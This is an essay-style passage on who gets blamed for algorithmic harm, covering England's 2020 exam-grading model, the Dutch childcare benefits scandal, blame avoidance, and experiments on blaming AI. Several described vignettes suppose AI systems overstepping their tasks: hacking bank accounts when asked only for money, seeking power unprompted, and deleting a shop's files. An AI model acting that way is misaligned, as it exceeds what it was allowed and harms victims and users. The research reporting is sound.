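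Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. It measured class size by taking the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of this year's entry and the total entry over the earlier years. Above 15, the formula alone set the grades. Below 5, the teachers' grades stood, and in between Ofqual blended the two. Priya's class, with 20 students now and 60 before, scores 30. A private school with three history students this year and nine over the previous three years scores 4.5. If its teacher put down three As, all three students got As, even if the school had never had more than one A in a year.

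Private schools gained because they tend to have smaller classes and teach more of the subjects that few students take. In Latin, 72% of schools had entries too small for any statistical adjustment, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 points above Ofqual's prediction. In maths, where 9% of schools had such small entries, it was 0.4 points above. Across all subjects, according to The Guardian (2020), the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points at private schools, 2 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and other colleges, which teach large classes. A reader of FFT Education Datalab (2020) objected that private schools started from a much higher base, and that their relative increase was nearly the same as at comprehensives (10.8% against 10.1%). The objection is fair for comprehensives, but the colleges gained almost nothing on either measure.

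### The results and the reversal

Ofqual released the A-level grades on 13 August. It had lowered 39.1% of the grades teachers submitted, about 280,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student can lose a university place by missing a single grade.

In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained why students would not accept the 2020 grades. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, and all reasonably think of themselves as A students. In a normal year, 200 of them do badly in the exam and get a B. In 2020 Ofqual in effect picked the 200 in advance, using statistics and the teachers' rankings, and those students had no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

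Students protested in London and other cities, some chanting obscenities about "the algorithm". Many also called for Williamson to leave office. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August, a week after releasing its results. Williamson responded the night before the English results by promising that students could appeal using their results from mock exams, which schools set for practice. Ofqual had warned him that it could not be sure of handling such appeals properly, because few students had sat full mocks under exam conditions.

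At about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules for these appeals, which Williamson's department had approved. According to Taylor, Williamson phoned that evening to say the rules did not match government policy, and Ofqual's board met at about ten and withdrew them. Williamson told the House of Commons Education Committee a month later that he had not asked Ofqual to take the rules down. The board decided on Sunday 16 August to abandon the model, and the government announced the reversal the next day. Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one.

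The teachers' grades helped private schools too. Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn* (2020) reported that the share of A and A* grades had risen since 2019 by 16.6 percentage points at private schools and 12.7 at state schools. The gap therefore widened by about 3.9 points after the reversal, compared with roughly 2.7 between private schools and comprehensives under the model. Taylor's claim that the model had reduced private schools' advantage was probably true compared with the teachers' grades, though it sounded absurd to many people in August.

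### What the ministers, Ofqual and the model each did

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By this test, the model was one cause of Priya's B, along with the order to hold down results, her school's past grades and her teacher's ranking. They also argue that a system like this can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act differently.

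Williamson had alternatives to calculated grades. In March, Ofqual advised him to hold exams with social distancing if possible, to delay them if not, and to calculate grades only if neither would work. He cancelled the exams and, according to Taylor, announced calculated grades without consulting Ofqual again. Williamson defended this by saying that by 18 March Ofqual's chief regulator also thought exams were unworkable, and that poorer students would have been the most likely to miss exams in September. Governments in all four parts of the United Kingdom had adopted the same policy. This is a reasonable defence of the March decision, but a much weaker defence of his decision in August to go ahead with England's system after watching Scotland's collapse.

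Ofqual designed the model and was solely responsible for its details. It knew about the small classes and the exceptional students, and it had the teachers' grades by mid-June, which left two months to look for individual results that made no sense. In July the Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that people could check it. Ofqual published the details only on results day, as the committee's chair, Robert Halfon (2020), complained. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help, but Ofqual attached confidentiality conditions that the society would not accept.

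In a written statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) admitted that it could have refused Williamson's direction, and apologised. It also said that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. The failure of four different models in four countries partly supports this. But all four lowered students' grades partly because of how earlier students at their schools had done, so they are poor evidence about a system that avoided this, for instance by giving students who lost a grade a quick test of their own.

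Under the path model, ministers and Ofqual both deserved blame, and the grading algorithm deserved none. "Mutant" also suggests that the algorithm had turned into something nobody designed, but Ofqual said it had operated exactly as intended. Johnson had earlier called the grades "robust", as TheJournal.ie (2020) reported. His "mutant" phrase was scapegoating in the full sense, because it blamed something that could not deserve blame and drew attention away from his own government. The head of England's largest teaching union called it "brazen", according to PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020).

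Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned, and Williamson denied forcing her out, as Mellor (2020) reported. Within days of her resignation, Johnson removed Jonathan Slater, the top civil servant at the education department, saying the department needed "fresh official leadership". Williamson kept his job for another year.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the United Kingdom, reviewed all four models in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). It declined to judge whether any of the exam regulators had performed well or badly. It thought their staff had acted with integrity and that any model would have struggled to win public confidence. But the regulators had relied heavily on the ability of statistics to predict a single grade for each person, had not fully explained the limits, and had checked few individual results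 before release. The office thought a main cause of the anger was the impression that poorer students had lost out, although the regulators' analyses found that gaps between groups had not widened. One of its recommendations was that whoever commissions a model, typically a minister, should have a clearly stated role, separate from that of the people who build it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

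In the Netherlands, a risk model was part of a much worse injustice, and there ministers were blamed. Working parents could claim a benefit that covered much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked claims afterwards. In 2013, news broke that gangs had been collecting Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians who did not live in the country, and politicians demanded tougher action against fraud.

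From that year the tax authority used a model trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Each month the model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For some years the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International added that the officials who examined a file had no information about why its score was high.

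Officials used the model to choose whom to check, and their own decisions afterwards ruined families. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000 and a couple received €10,000 in benefit, leaving them €2,000 to pay. If they could prove they had paid only €1,700 of their share, the tax authority reclaimed the full €10,000 rather than the missing €300, sometimes for several years at once. Officials also refused a normal repayment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. Thousands of families ended up with debts in the tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

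Officials said that the law required this. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed with them until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed them to reclaim a proportionate amount. By then, parents had been losing their appeals for years.

The model played no part in many victims' cases. In 2014 officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without establishing that those families had cheated. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate the families, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

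By a rough estimate, the all-or-nothing rule caused most of the financial damage, and people could have changed it. Without the model, officials would have found other families to check, possibly with less discrimination, and still ruined many of them. With the model but without the rule, families with foreign nationality would still have faced unfair suspicion, but a missing €300 would usually have led to a bill for €300 or a little more.

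In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. By then two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had spent years extracting documents, journalists had published internal warnings, and parents had letters from officials demanding repayment. Few people had heard of the risk model, so the government had no well-known algorithm to blame. The cabinet also gave up relatively little by resigning, because an election was due in March anyway. Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister.

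### Blame avoidance

Political scientists use the term blame avoidance for what officials and organisations do to escape blame for a failure. R. Kent Weaver, an American political scientist, argued in a 1986 article that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters notice losses more than equal gains. The English results illustrate this. Even under the model, the share of grades at A or above was 2.4 points higher than in 2019, a large rise for one year, but the public did not celebrate it.

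In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood of Oxford University divided methods of avoiding blame into three kinds. One kind, presentational strategies, changes how a failure looks through excuses, apologies, distraction or silence. "Mutant algorithm" was an excuse of this kind, much like a bank clerk saying that the computer did it. Dutch officials relied more on silence. They gave parents case files with many pages blacked out, and the government withheld internal notes from parliament.

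Agency strategies make somebody else formally responsible. Williamson told MPs that Ofqual was independent and did not have to follow his directions, while Ofqual told them that he had made the policy. Both statements were true, which makes this arrangement very useful for avoiding blame. In the Netherlands, one ministry was responsible for childcare policy and another for the tax authority, and former ministers told the parliamentary committee that they had lacked information from the other ministry.

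Policy strategies are less visible, because officials adopt them before anything goes wrong. They choose a rule or procedure that leaves nobody with a decision to answer for. A formula is ideal: no official at Ofqual ever looked at Priya and decided she deserved a B. The Dutch tax authority got the same protection from a strict reading of the law, with no need for a computer. (Experiments have since tested whether delegating a harsh choice to a machine really protects the person who delegates it.)

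Two of the strategies Weaver lists describe how the exam and benefits cases ended. Politicians "jump on the bandwagon" when they adopt a popular position they had opposed, as Williamson did in January 2021 when he promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". They "circle the wagons" when they share the blame so widely that no individual suffers much. When Rutte's cabinet resigned together, it accepted responsibility but also spread it.

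Governments can have good reasons to use a formula or an independent regulator. A formula can stop an official from favouring his friends, and a government that set exam grades itself would be tempted to raise them before an election. Governments use these arrangements to avoid blame when they choose them and then deny that they made a choice.

### Was "the algorithm" a fair target?

There is a good case that English students who blamed "the algorithm" in 2020 were using the term as shorthand for a policy, rather than scapegoating a formula. The formula put into numbers the government's decision that results in 2020 should look like those in 2019, and that a student's school could count against her. Students wanted ministers to withdraw that decision and award the teachers' grades. A teenager who had lost a place to study medicine could hardly be expected to describe the policy in technical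 terms, and many of the protesters named Williamson as well.

This reply is mostly right about the protesters, who took their demands to the people who could meet them, much as the Nottinghamshire knitters did. It does not excuse Johnson, who used the same word, "algorithm", to avoid mentioning his government's role.

However, the shorthand allowed the government to treat the technique as the problem and leave the policy question unanswered. In 2021 it cancelled exams again and let teachers set grades with no statistical adjustment. The Royal Statistical Society warned in *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021) that this put quality control at risk. About 70% of A-level grades at private schools that year were an A or A*, compared with 39% at comprehensives. Schools could still apply different standards, which was the unfairness Ofqual had tried to remove. There was no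 algorithm to blame this time, and the protests were much smaller.

### Trust afterwards

Much of the evidence on trust after the exam affair is opinion rather than measurement. In *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation was concerned that the affair had damaged confidence in statistical models. It said the risk of a backlash against public algorithms now seemed more real, however "right" the algorithm might be. It also feared that public bodies would avoid useful models. It gave Williamson's promise about teachers as an example, but did not measure how many bodies had changed their plans.

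A dispute over housing in England in the autumn of 2020 fits this concern well. Conservative MPs who disliked a proposed formula for how many homes each area should build began calling it a "mutant algorithm" too. The government revised the formula in December. The original version put a lot of new homes in the MPs' constituencies, so they had ordinary political reasons to object and would probably have fought it under any name. But Johnson's excuse had given them an insult they could use against any government calculation they wanted to stop.

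Surveys by the Dutch national statistics office found that the share of adults who trusted the lower house of parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022. The benefits scandal may have contributed, but so may the pandemic, a record-long attempt to form a new government and rising energy prices. The scandal also did little to stop other agencies from using similar methods. The office that pays Dutch student grants had used a risk profile to select students for fraud checks since 2012, and it continued until journalists reported in 2023 that most of the students it accused had a migration background.

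## Experiments since 2020 on who is blamed when an AI does harm

Boris Johnson's "mutant algorithm" excuse could only work if people were willing to blame a machine. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have tested that willingness in many experiments. Most use vignettes, short invented stories in which an AI system harms somebody. The researchers recruit readers online, change one detail for some of them, such as whether a person or a machine made the mistake, and ask everyone how much blame each party deserves.

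This work began before 2020. In 2015 Bertram Malle and others asked people to judge either a human or a robot that could save several lives by sacrificing one. People blamed the robot more than the human for refusing to make the sacrifice.

### The same mistake by a person and by a machine

In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published a set of vignettes about cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a human driver and an automated one; one drove and the other was supposed to step in if something went wrong. When only one driver had made a mistake, readers blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, readers blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues expected the public to under-react to faulty automation, and they warned against leaving the safety standards for such cars to juries. In the Tempe crash, both the safety driver and the automated system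 had failed, but the courts punished only the safety driver.

A year later Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado got what looks like the opposite result. They compared a self-driving car with one driven by a human, in traffic situations of varying difficulty. People took the difficulty into account for both but blamed the automated car more in every situation.

The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Awad's participants judged two parties to the same crash, so they could blame a human. Franklin's participants judged separate crashes, and the self-driving car had no human driver. If both patterns hold outside the laboratory, people will put little blame on an automated system when a careless person is also involved, but will blame it more than they would a human when the system acts alone.

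In 2022 Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. Bigman's team attributed this to perceived motive, because people suspect that a manager who rejects women is prejudiced but few suspect that of a program.

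This protection has a limit. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) told 209 Americans about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. Some readers learned no reason, some learned that Taylor lacked experience, and some learned that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. The sexist reason clearly increased blame for the system's developer and for the company that used it, but not for the system. The study had no human manager for comparison, so its result doesn't contradict Bigman's. Perhaps the stated reason makes up for the missing motive, since somebody had to build a system that could reject applicants for being women.

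In the same experiment, the harmless explanation, that Taylor lacked experience, made no difference to how much people blamed the developer or the company. This result does not support a popular argument made by advocates of explainable AI, that the people behind AI systems will be easier to hold responsible if the systems give reasons for their decisions.

### Hiding behind a machine

The English exam grades and the Dutch benefit checks raised the question of whether people in charge can escape blame by letting a machine decide. Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl tested this in a laboratory in 2021. Decision-makers could delegate a harmful decision to another person or to a machine, and they escaped punishment more easily when they chose the machine. The researchers concluded that machines give people an extra incentive to delegate decisions they don't want to answer for.

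How much protection from blame a person gets seems to depend on the instructions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with British and American readers about a theft from bank accounts. In some versions, a user ordered an AI system to hack the accounts. In others, the user only asked it to make money and it chose to hack, or it decided by itself to gather money in pursuit of power. There were also versions in which the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Readers rated how much blame the human and the AI system each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

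| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

Using a machine did not visibly reduce the blame on a person who ordered the crime. Readers blamed him as much as they blamed a person who carried out the hacking on a machine's orders. When the user made only a vague request, blame fell by almost half. This is mostly fair, because the user in that version was innocent. But a dishonest user could be vague on purpose, and a court would struggle to tell the difference.

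The user in the third row averaged 49 out of 100 for blame, which is odd because he had set neither the goal nor the method, and the path model gives little reason to blame him. Readers also blamed the AI system no more when it chose its own goal than when it chose only the method.

People may be held more responsible for a team's wrongdoing when their teammate is an AI system than when it is another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team had done something wrong, such as turning down applicants unfairly, and the story did not reveal which member was at fault. Readers rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when both were human. This happened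 even when readers imagined themselves as the human. In the last study, they rated their own responsibility at 56 when paired with an AI system and 45 when paired with a colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues tested several explanations and found that the extra responsibility depended on how much autonomy readers thought the AI system had, not on whether they thought it had a mind. A machine with narrow instructions seemed less free to act differently, so readers thought the person beside it should have stepped in. The effect appeared in all four studies, but they were all about bank lending and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. Accepting blame in an imaginary bank also has no consequences, and a real loan officer facing dismissal might be much quicker to accuse the software.

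The two sets of results suggest that an executive who hands a decision over to a machine may get some protection from blame, as in Feier's laboratory, while the clerk left to work beside the machine is held more responsible, much like the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. This is a guess, because nobody has yet tested both people in the same scenario.

### Whether people think a machine can be guilty

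The rating scales don't show what people mean when they blame a machine. They may mean only that it malfunctioned. In 2021, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer examined this with 513 people, who read about a human, a company or a robot that knowingly risked serious harm. The harm followed in some versions and not in others. People blamed the three agents about equally and thought them similarly reckless. Stuart and Kneer then let readers say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a manner of speaking, but readers mostly did not choose that option.

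People blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it did not, although a bad outcome usually makes people judge more harshly. Stuart and Kneer suggested that once somebody has been hurt, readers sense the danger of excusing a responsible human. Nguyen and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that people blame the three agents similarly, while Carro and Lagnado cited it as evidence that people blame the robot less.

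Lima and colleagues found that people disagree about whether blaming a machine makes sense. In their second study, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system classed a patient named Taylor as non-urgent although she had symptoms of a heart attack. In the version half of them read, she died after waiting eight hours. Her death increased blame most for the hospital, while a sexist explanation for the decision most affected blame for the developer. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI system. The researchers noticed that participants who mentioned the programmers or the hospital in their written reasons tended to blame the system less.

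A third study was meant to vary how autonomous the system seemed, but it did not change people's impression of it. The written answers showed that people who thought machines were not suitable targets of blame did not blame the system, while the others blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. An average score in the middle of the scale can therefore be misleading, because it may combine two groups with opposite views.

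For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about chatbots in general, then had them judge seven mock conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. Only about a third mentioned bad behaviour when asked general questions about the technology. When Banks asked directly how AI could be bad, 17 described people misusing it, and one called such misuse "a people problem".

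The 28 interviewees did not always judge the mock conversations by how much harm the chatbot did. Sixteen thought it was bad behaviour when the chatbot demoralised somebody who had asked for encouragement after a rough day, while 25 thought so when it gave absurd advice on writing a paper. A common complaint about most of the conversations was that the chatbot had not done what the user asked. Conservatives were hard to recruit and 28 people cannot represent a population, but the interviews suggest that people who blame an AI often mean roughly that a tool did not work.

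### Where the blame goes when the machine cannot take it

An AI system cannot stand trial, so a juror who wants to blame it has to blame somebody else or assign less blame overall. The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, which began with Mr V and the fake kidnapping, is the most direct test of what people do in that situation.

The 199 jurors first had a short lesson on fault in American law, which requires that an act be careless, that the harm depend on it, and that the harm be foreseeable. They then judged their two stories in three rounds. In the first round they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had built and deployed the AI system, and the system itself. In the second round the researchers told them that the system could bear no legal fault and asked them to divide 100% among the other three. In the last round they learned how the law would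 turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the amounts.

The 36% figure counts jurors who blamed the AI system in at least one of their two stories (69 of the 190 who passed the checks in both). Jurors overall blamed it in 97 of 389 answers, or a quarter. The share varied widely by story. When an AI system deleted a shop's files while fixing a neighbour's website, 37% of answers gave it some fault. In the kidnapping story, where nobody could show that the AI system's recording was the one the scammer used, 16% did.

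In a third story, an author with a $100,000 book deal emails his unpublished novel to a few friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The company trains the system on users' uploads unless they opt out, and the system later reproduces long passages for strangers, who post them online. The publisher cancels the deal.

Three jurors first assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the system, each divided the blame differently. One gave the system's 15% to the company. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, reasoning that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". The third gave 25% to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor.

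Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that is first assigned to the AI system but ends up on the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways, each with a different definition of no leakage.

Call the first-round shares of the victim, deployer and user *V*₁, *D*₁ and *U*₁, and the second-round shares *V*₂, *D*₂ and *U*₂. The AI system's share in the first round is *a*. Absolute leakage assumes that the deployer should absorb all of *a*, so any increase for the other two counts:

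*L*(absolute) = (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + (*U*₂ − *U*₁) = *a* − (*D*₂ − *D*₁)

Proportional leakage assumes that all three shares should grow by the same factor until they add up to 100 again. That factor is *k* = 100/(100 − *a*), and only increases beyond it count:

*L*(proportional) = (*V*₂ − *kV*₁) + (*U*₂ − *kU*₁) = *kD*₁ − *D*₂

With *a* at 15, *k* is about 1.18, so the rescaled shares are roughly 12, 47 and 41.

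| Second answer | Author | Company | Editor | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company absorbs the 15 points | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| All shares rescaled | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| Blame moves to author and editor | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

If each defendant pays only for its own share and the editor cannot pay, the author recovers $55,000 from the company under the answer in the top row, $47,000 under the middle one and $30,000 under the bottom one.

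By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%). It went only to the victim in 23 answers, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This measure excludes two jurors who had given the AI system all the blame, because they left no other shares to rescale. The researchers ignored shifts of up to one point, or up to a tenth of the AI system's original share if that was larger.

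### Why the choice of baseline is a moral choice

The jurors' answers are nearly the same in both calculations, so the gap between 73% and 27% comes entirely from a decision about who should pay for the machine.

Assigning the whole share to the deployer treats the AI system as the deployer's employee or product. American courts generally make an employer answer for an employee's fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two. On this view, a company should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with an AI agent. The product comparison supports much the same conclusion, because a manufacturer can insure against defects and spread the cost over its customers. One juror said that "if a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

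Rescaling treats the AI system like a bankrupt defendant, whose share of fault courts usually divide among the other defendants in proportion to their own. In a California case, the remaining shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. This is fair when the bankrupt defendant had no connection to any of the others. The comparison is weaker for an AI system because it is connected to the company that built it, trained it and sold access to it. Rescaling assigns the author of the novel part of the blame for a fault in somebody else's product.

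Full absorption can be unfair too. A juror may already have counted the company's poor design in its 40%, so adding the system's 15% would blame the company twice for the same failing. And in two of the four stories, which supplied 25 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI system, the researchers gave the company no causal part in the harm. If a juror gave the system a few points in the kidnapping case and later moved them to the man who had made and shared the fake recordings, this counts as a leak under the absolute measure, although he had far more to do with the harm than the company did. The 73% figure therefore includes some cases in which a juror moved blame to someone who deserved it more than the company did.

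The proportional figure is the safer evidence that something goes wrong, but no group of jurors answered the second round with the AI system still on the list, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed anyway. The juror in the bottom row of the table had 15 points to redistribute, but the author and editor gained 25. The other 10 came from the company, so this juror also changed their mind about the company. The researchers showed jurors their earlier answers to rule out forgetting, but the jurors could still have reconsidered.

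The exact percentages are also hard to trust, which matters because leakage depends on how much fault each party receives. The jurors had answered yes-or-no questions about each party, based on the path model. They were fairly consistent about which party was worse. When their answers put one party in a worse position than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

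In the last round, some jurors learned of legal rules under which a small change in the percentages of fault can greatly change how much money the victim gets. Under one rule, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. Under another, called joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. A sympathetic juror could have adjusted the percentages to get the victim paid, but few did. Among jurors who learned of such a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who were not told of one.

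The jurors who moved a share of blame across a threshold that changed who would pay never mentioned the money. One had blamed the victim for 50% of a loss, which would have left him with nothing, and lowered this to 49% while repeating the same reasons. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the level at which it could have to pay the other parties' shares too, by assuming that it had made a promise, not mentioned in the story, to keep the manuscript safe.

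Nguyen and colleagues argue that the rarity of such answers supports changing the law to impose joint and several liability on anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company even if the jury put most of the blame on a user who could not pay. They concede that this would burden small developers. It would also do nothing for victims who were assigned the machine's blame, as in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim. Their evidence that jurors would not abuse the rule comes from people who sat alone at a screen and judged an invented plaintiff's case, with no lawyer appealing to their sympathy.

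### Human-like language

Makers and journalists often describe AI systems as if they were people, and critics such as Cooper and colleagues suspect that this makes it easier to blame the systems. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this suspicion in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans several pages of published articles about either chatbots' language models or the systems that recommend films and products. One version said the models "think" and "make decisions", while the other described the same material in terms of patterns, mechanisms and companies that use algorithms. Before and after reading, people answered questions about AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was for small and large harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

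The wording made little or no difference. For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" for all three responsibility rankings and nearly every other measure. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI system's.

After reading articles warning of catastrophe from AI, a smaller group of 97 people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence leaned toward no change in how responsible they held users or developers, and was inconclusive for AI systems. This suggests that alarming articles can make people more afraid of AI without changing which human they blame for a particular harm, at least within one sitting.

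Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure to such language might have an effect that a single session does not. Their articles were also neutral explanations of a technology. They did not test much more pointed human-like language, such as calling an agent "rogue" in a report of a break-in.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked the mock jurors how far the AI systems they used every day could plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The correlations between these ratings and the fault jurors had assigned to the AI system were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feeling, too weak to distinguish from zero. Two-thirds of the jurors rated the capacity for feeling at zero. Most of these jurors did not need to believe that an AI system could suffer to find one at fault, but some earlier research did link perceiving a mind in AI systems to blaming them, so the question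 remains open.

### Why the results conflict

In some of these experiments people blame machines more than humans, and in others less or about the same. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what was compared, as with the crashes. Much of the rest comes from how free the machine appears to be, and rewriting two sentences of a scenario can shift most of the blame between the machine and the human. In the bank theft scenario, readers blamed the AI system most when it had chosen the crime itself and the human had asked for something harmless. In the loan team scenario, nobody knew who had erred, and readers imagined a constrained assistant whose human partner should have been in charge.

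Readers' blame also depends on which parties they are asked to rate. Carro and Lagnado took the story in which the user only asks for money and added a developer who had released the system without the security tests that might have predicted the attack. Readers then judged the user less harshly, but their view of the AI system hardly changed. In another study, the researchers split the AI system into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing and readers rated each party on its own scale. The language model got 70 and the tool 79.

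When participants divide 100% of the blame, any share they give the AI system leaves less for everyone else, but separate ratings let them blame everyone heavily. A ranking, such as the one Hou used, gives the order of blame but no amounts, and including the AI system on the list hints that it is a proper target. Banks's interviewees had no such list when they talked about AI in general, and they often brought up programmers and users on their own. Fewer than 36% might have blamed the machine in the mock trial if the researchers had asked an open question.

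Lawyers, companies and campaigners have some influence over who is blamed, because they can choose how to describe an AI system. A company that describes its product as an independent agent invites people to blame the product. If it describes the same software as a tool under human supervision, people are more likely to blame the supervisor. Neither description changes what the company could have prevented or was obliged to prevent.

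### Blame in a survey and anger in the street

Vignettes show reasonably well how a detail changes a judgment, but they predict hostility poorly. Readers have lost nothing, are paid to answer and soon forget the case. The vignette also settles the facts, whereas after a real accident the company, the police and the victim's family may argue for months about what happened. Readers respond alone, without the mechanisms that spread fear, such as news coverage and pressure to join in.

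Most of the questions also concern blame rather than anger. A juror may assign an AI system 15% of the fault without feeling any anger toward it, and a man can point a revolver at a passing van without having worked out how much it is to blame. Bigman's team did ask about outrage, and Feier's team measured punishment, which is closer to behaviour. But none of these experiments tested whether people would boycott a product, vandalise a car or threaten an engineer.

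The participants are also unrepresentative. Nguyen's mock jurors all had a degree and had completed at least a hundred online studies, and Carro and Lagnado's participants were all in Britain or the United States. Such samples include few people who have lost a job or a relative to an AI system, who have the most reason to be angry. To learn how blame turns into hostility, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a real incident and record what they did in response.

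## Chatbots and driverless cars as targets, 2022–2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, most people had encountered AI in the news or through systems that ran in the background. Within three years, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, and residents of San Francisco and Los Angeles shared their streets with driverless taxis. Researchers could now study what people do when a real AI system angers them, without relying on invented stories.

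### What makes a system a target

Most AI systems attract no hostility. Hardly anyone resents the systems that banks use to spot stolen cards or that email providers use to filter spam. People have to notice a system before they can resent it. Dutch parents directed their anger at ministers and the tax authority, partly because few people had heard of the model that scored the applications.

A name or a persona makes a system easier to accuse. A story about something stupid that ChatGPT wrote is easier to retell than a fault in an unnamed scoring model, which takes a paragraph to explain. If Kuran and Sunstein are right about availability cascades, people will come to think that the faults that are easy to retell are more common than they are.

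A two-ton driverless car can injure people, and they can damage it, as they did with rocks in Chandler, but they can't physically attack a chatbot.

People sometimes attack a machine because they dislike the head of the company that makes it. In the spring of 2025, people in several countries burned Tesla cars and charging stations in anger at Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration. Many of the cars were parked at dealerships, so the attacks had little to do with AI.

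A system can have all four features without having done anything wrong. But the features are hard to separate from real harm, since cars on every street corner also have more chances to hit somebody. The best tests are pairs of similar systems that people treated differently, and few such pairs exist.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of paying customers' cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot work without processing what people type, so OpenAI cut off access from Italy.

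The Garante's press release, *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), listed four grounds for the order, all under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected, many of whom had never used ChatGPT. It appeared to have no legal basis for using those data to train its models. ChatGPT produced false statements about real people, which counts as processing inaccurate data. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

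On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used personal data in training, and link to the explanation where people would see it before signing up. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. Instead, it had to ask for consent or claim a "legitimate interest", which the law allows unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh the company's need. It had to give users and non-users separate ways to object to such training. It also had to let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. Everyone logging in from Italy had to declare their age.

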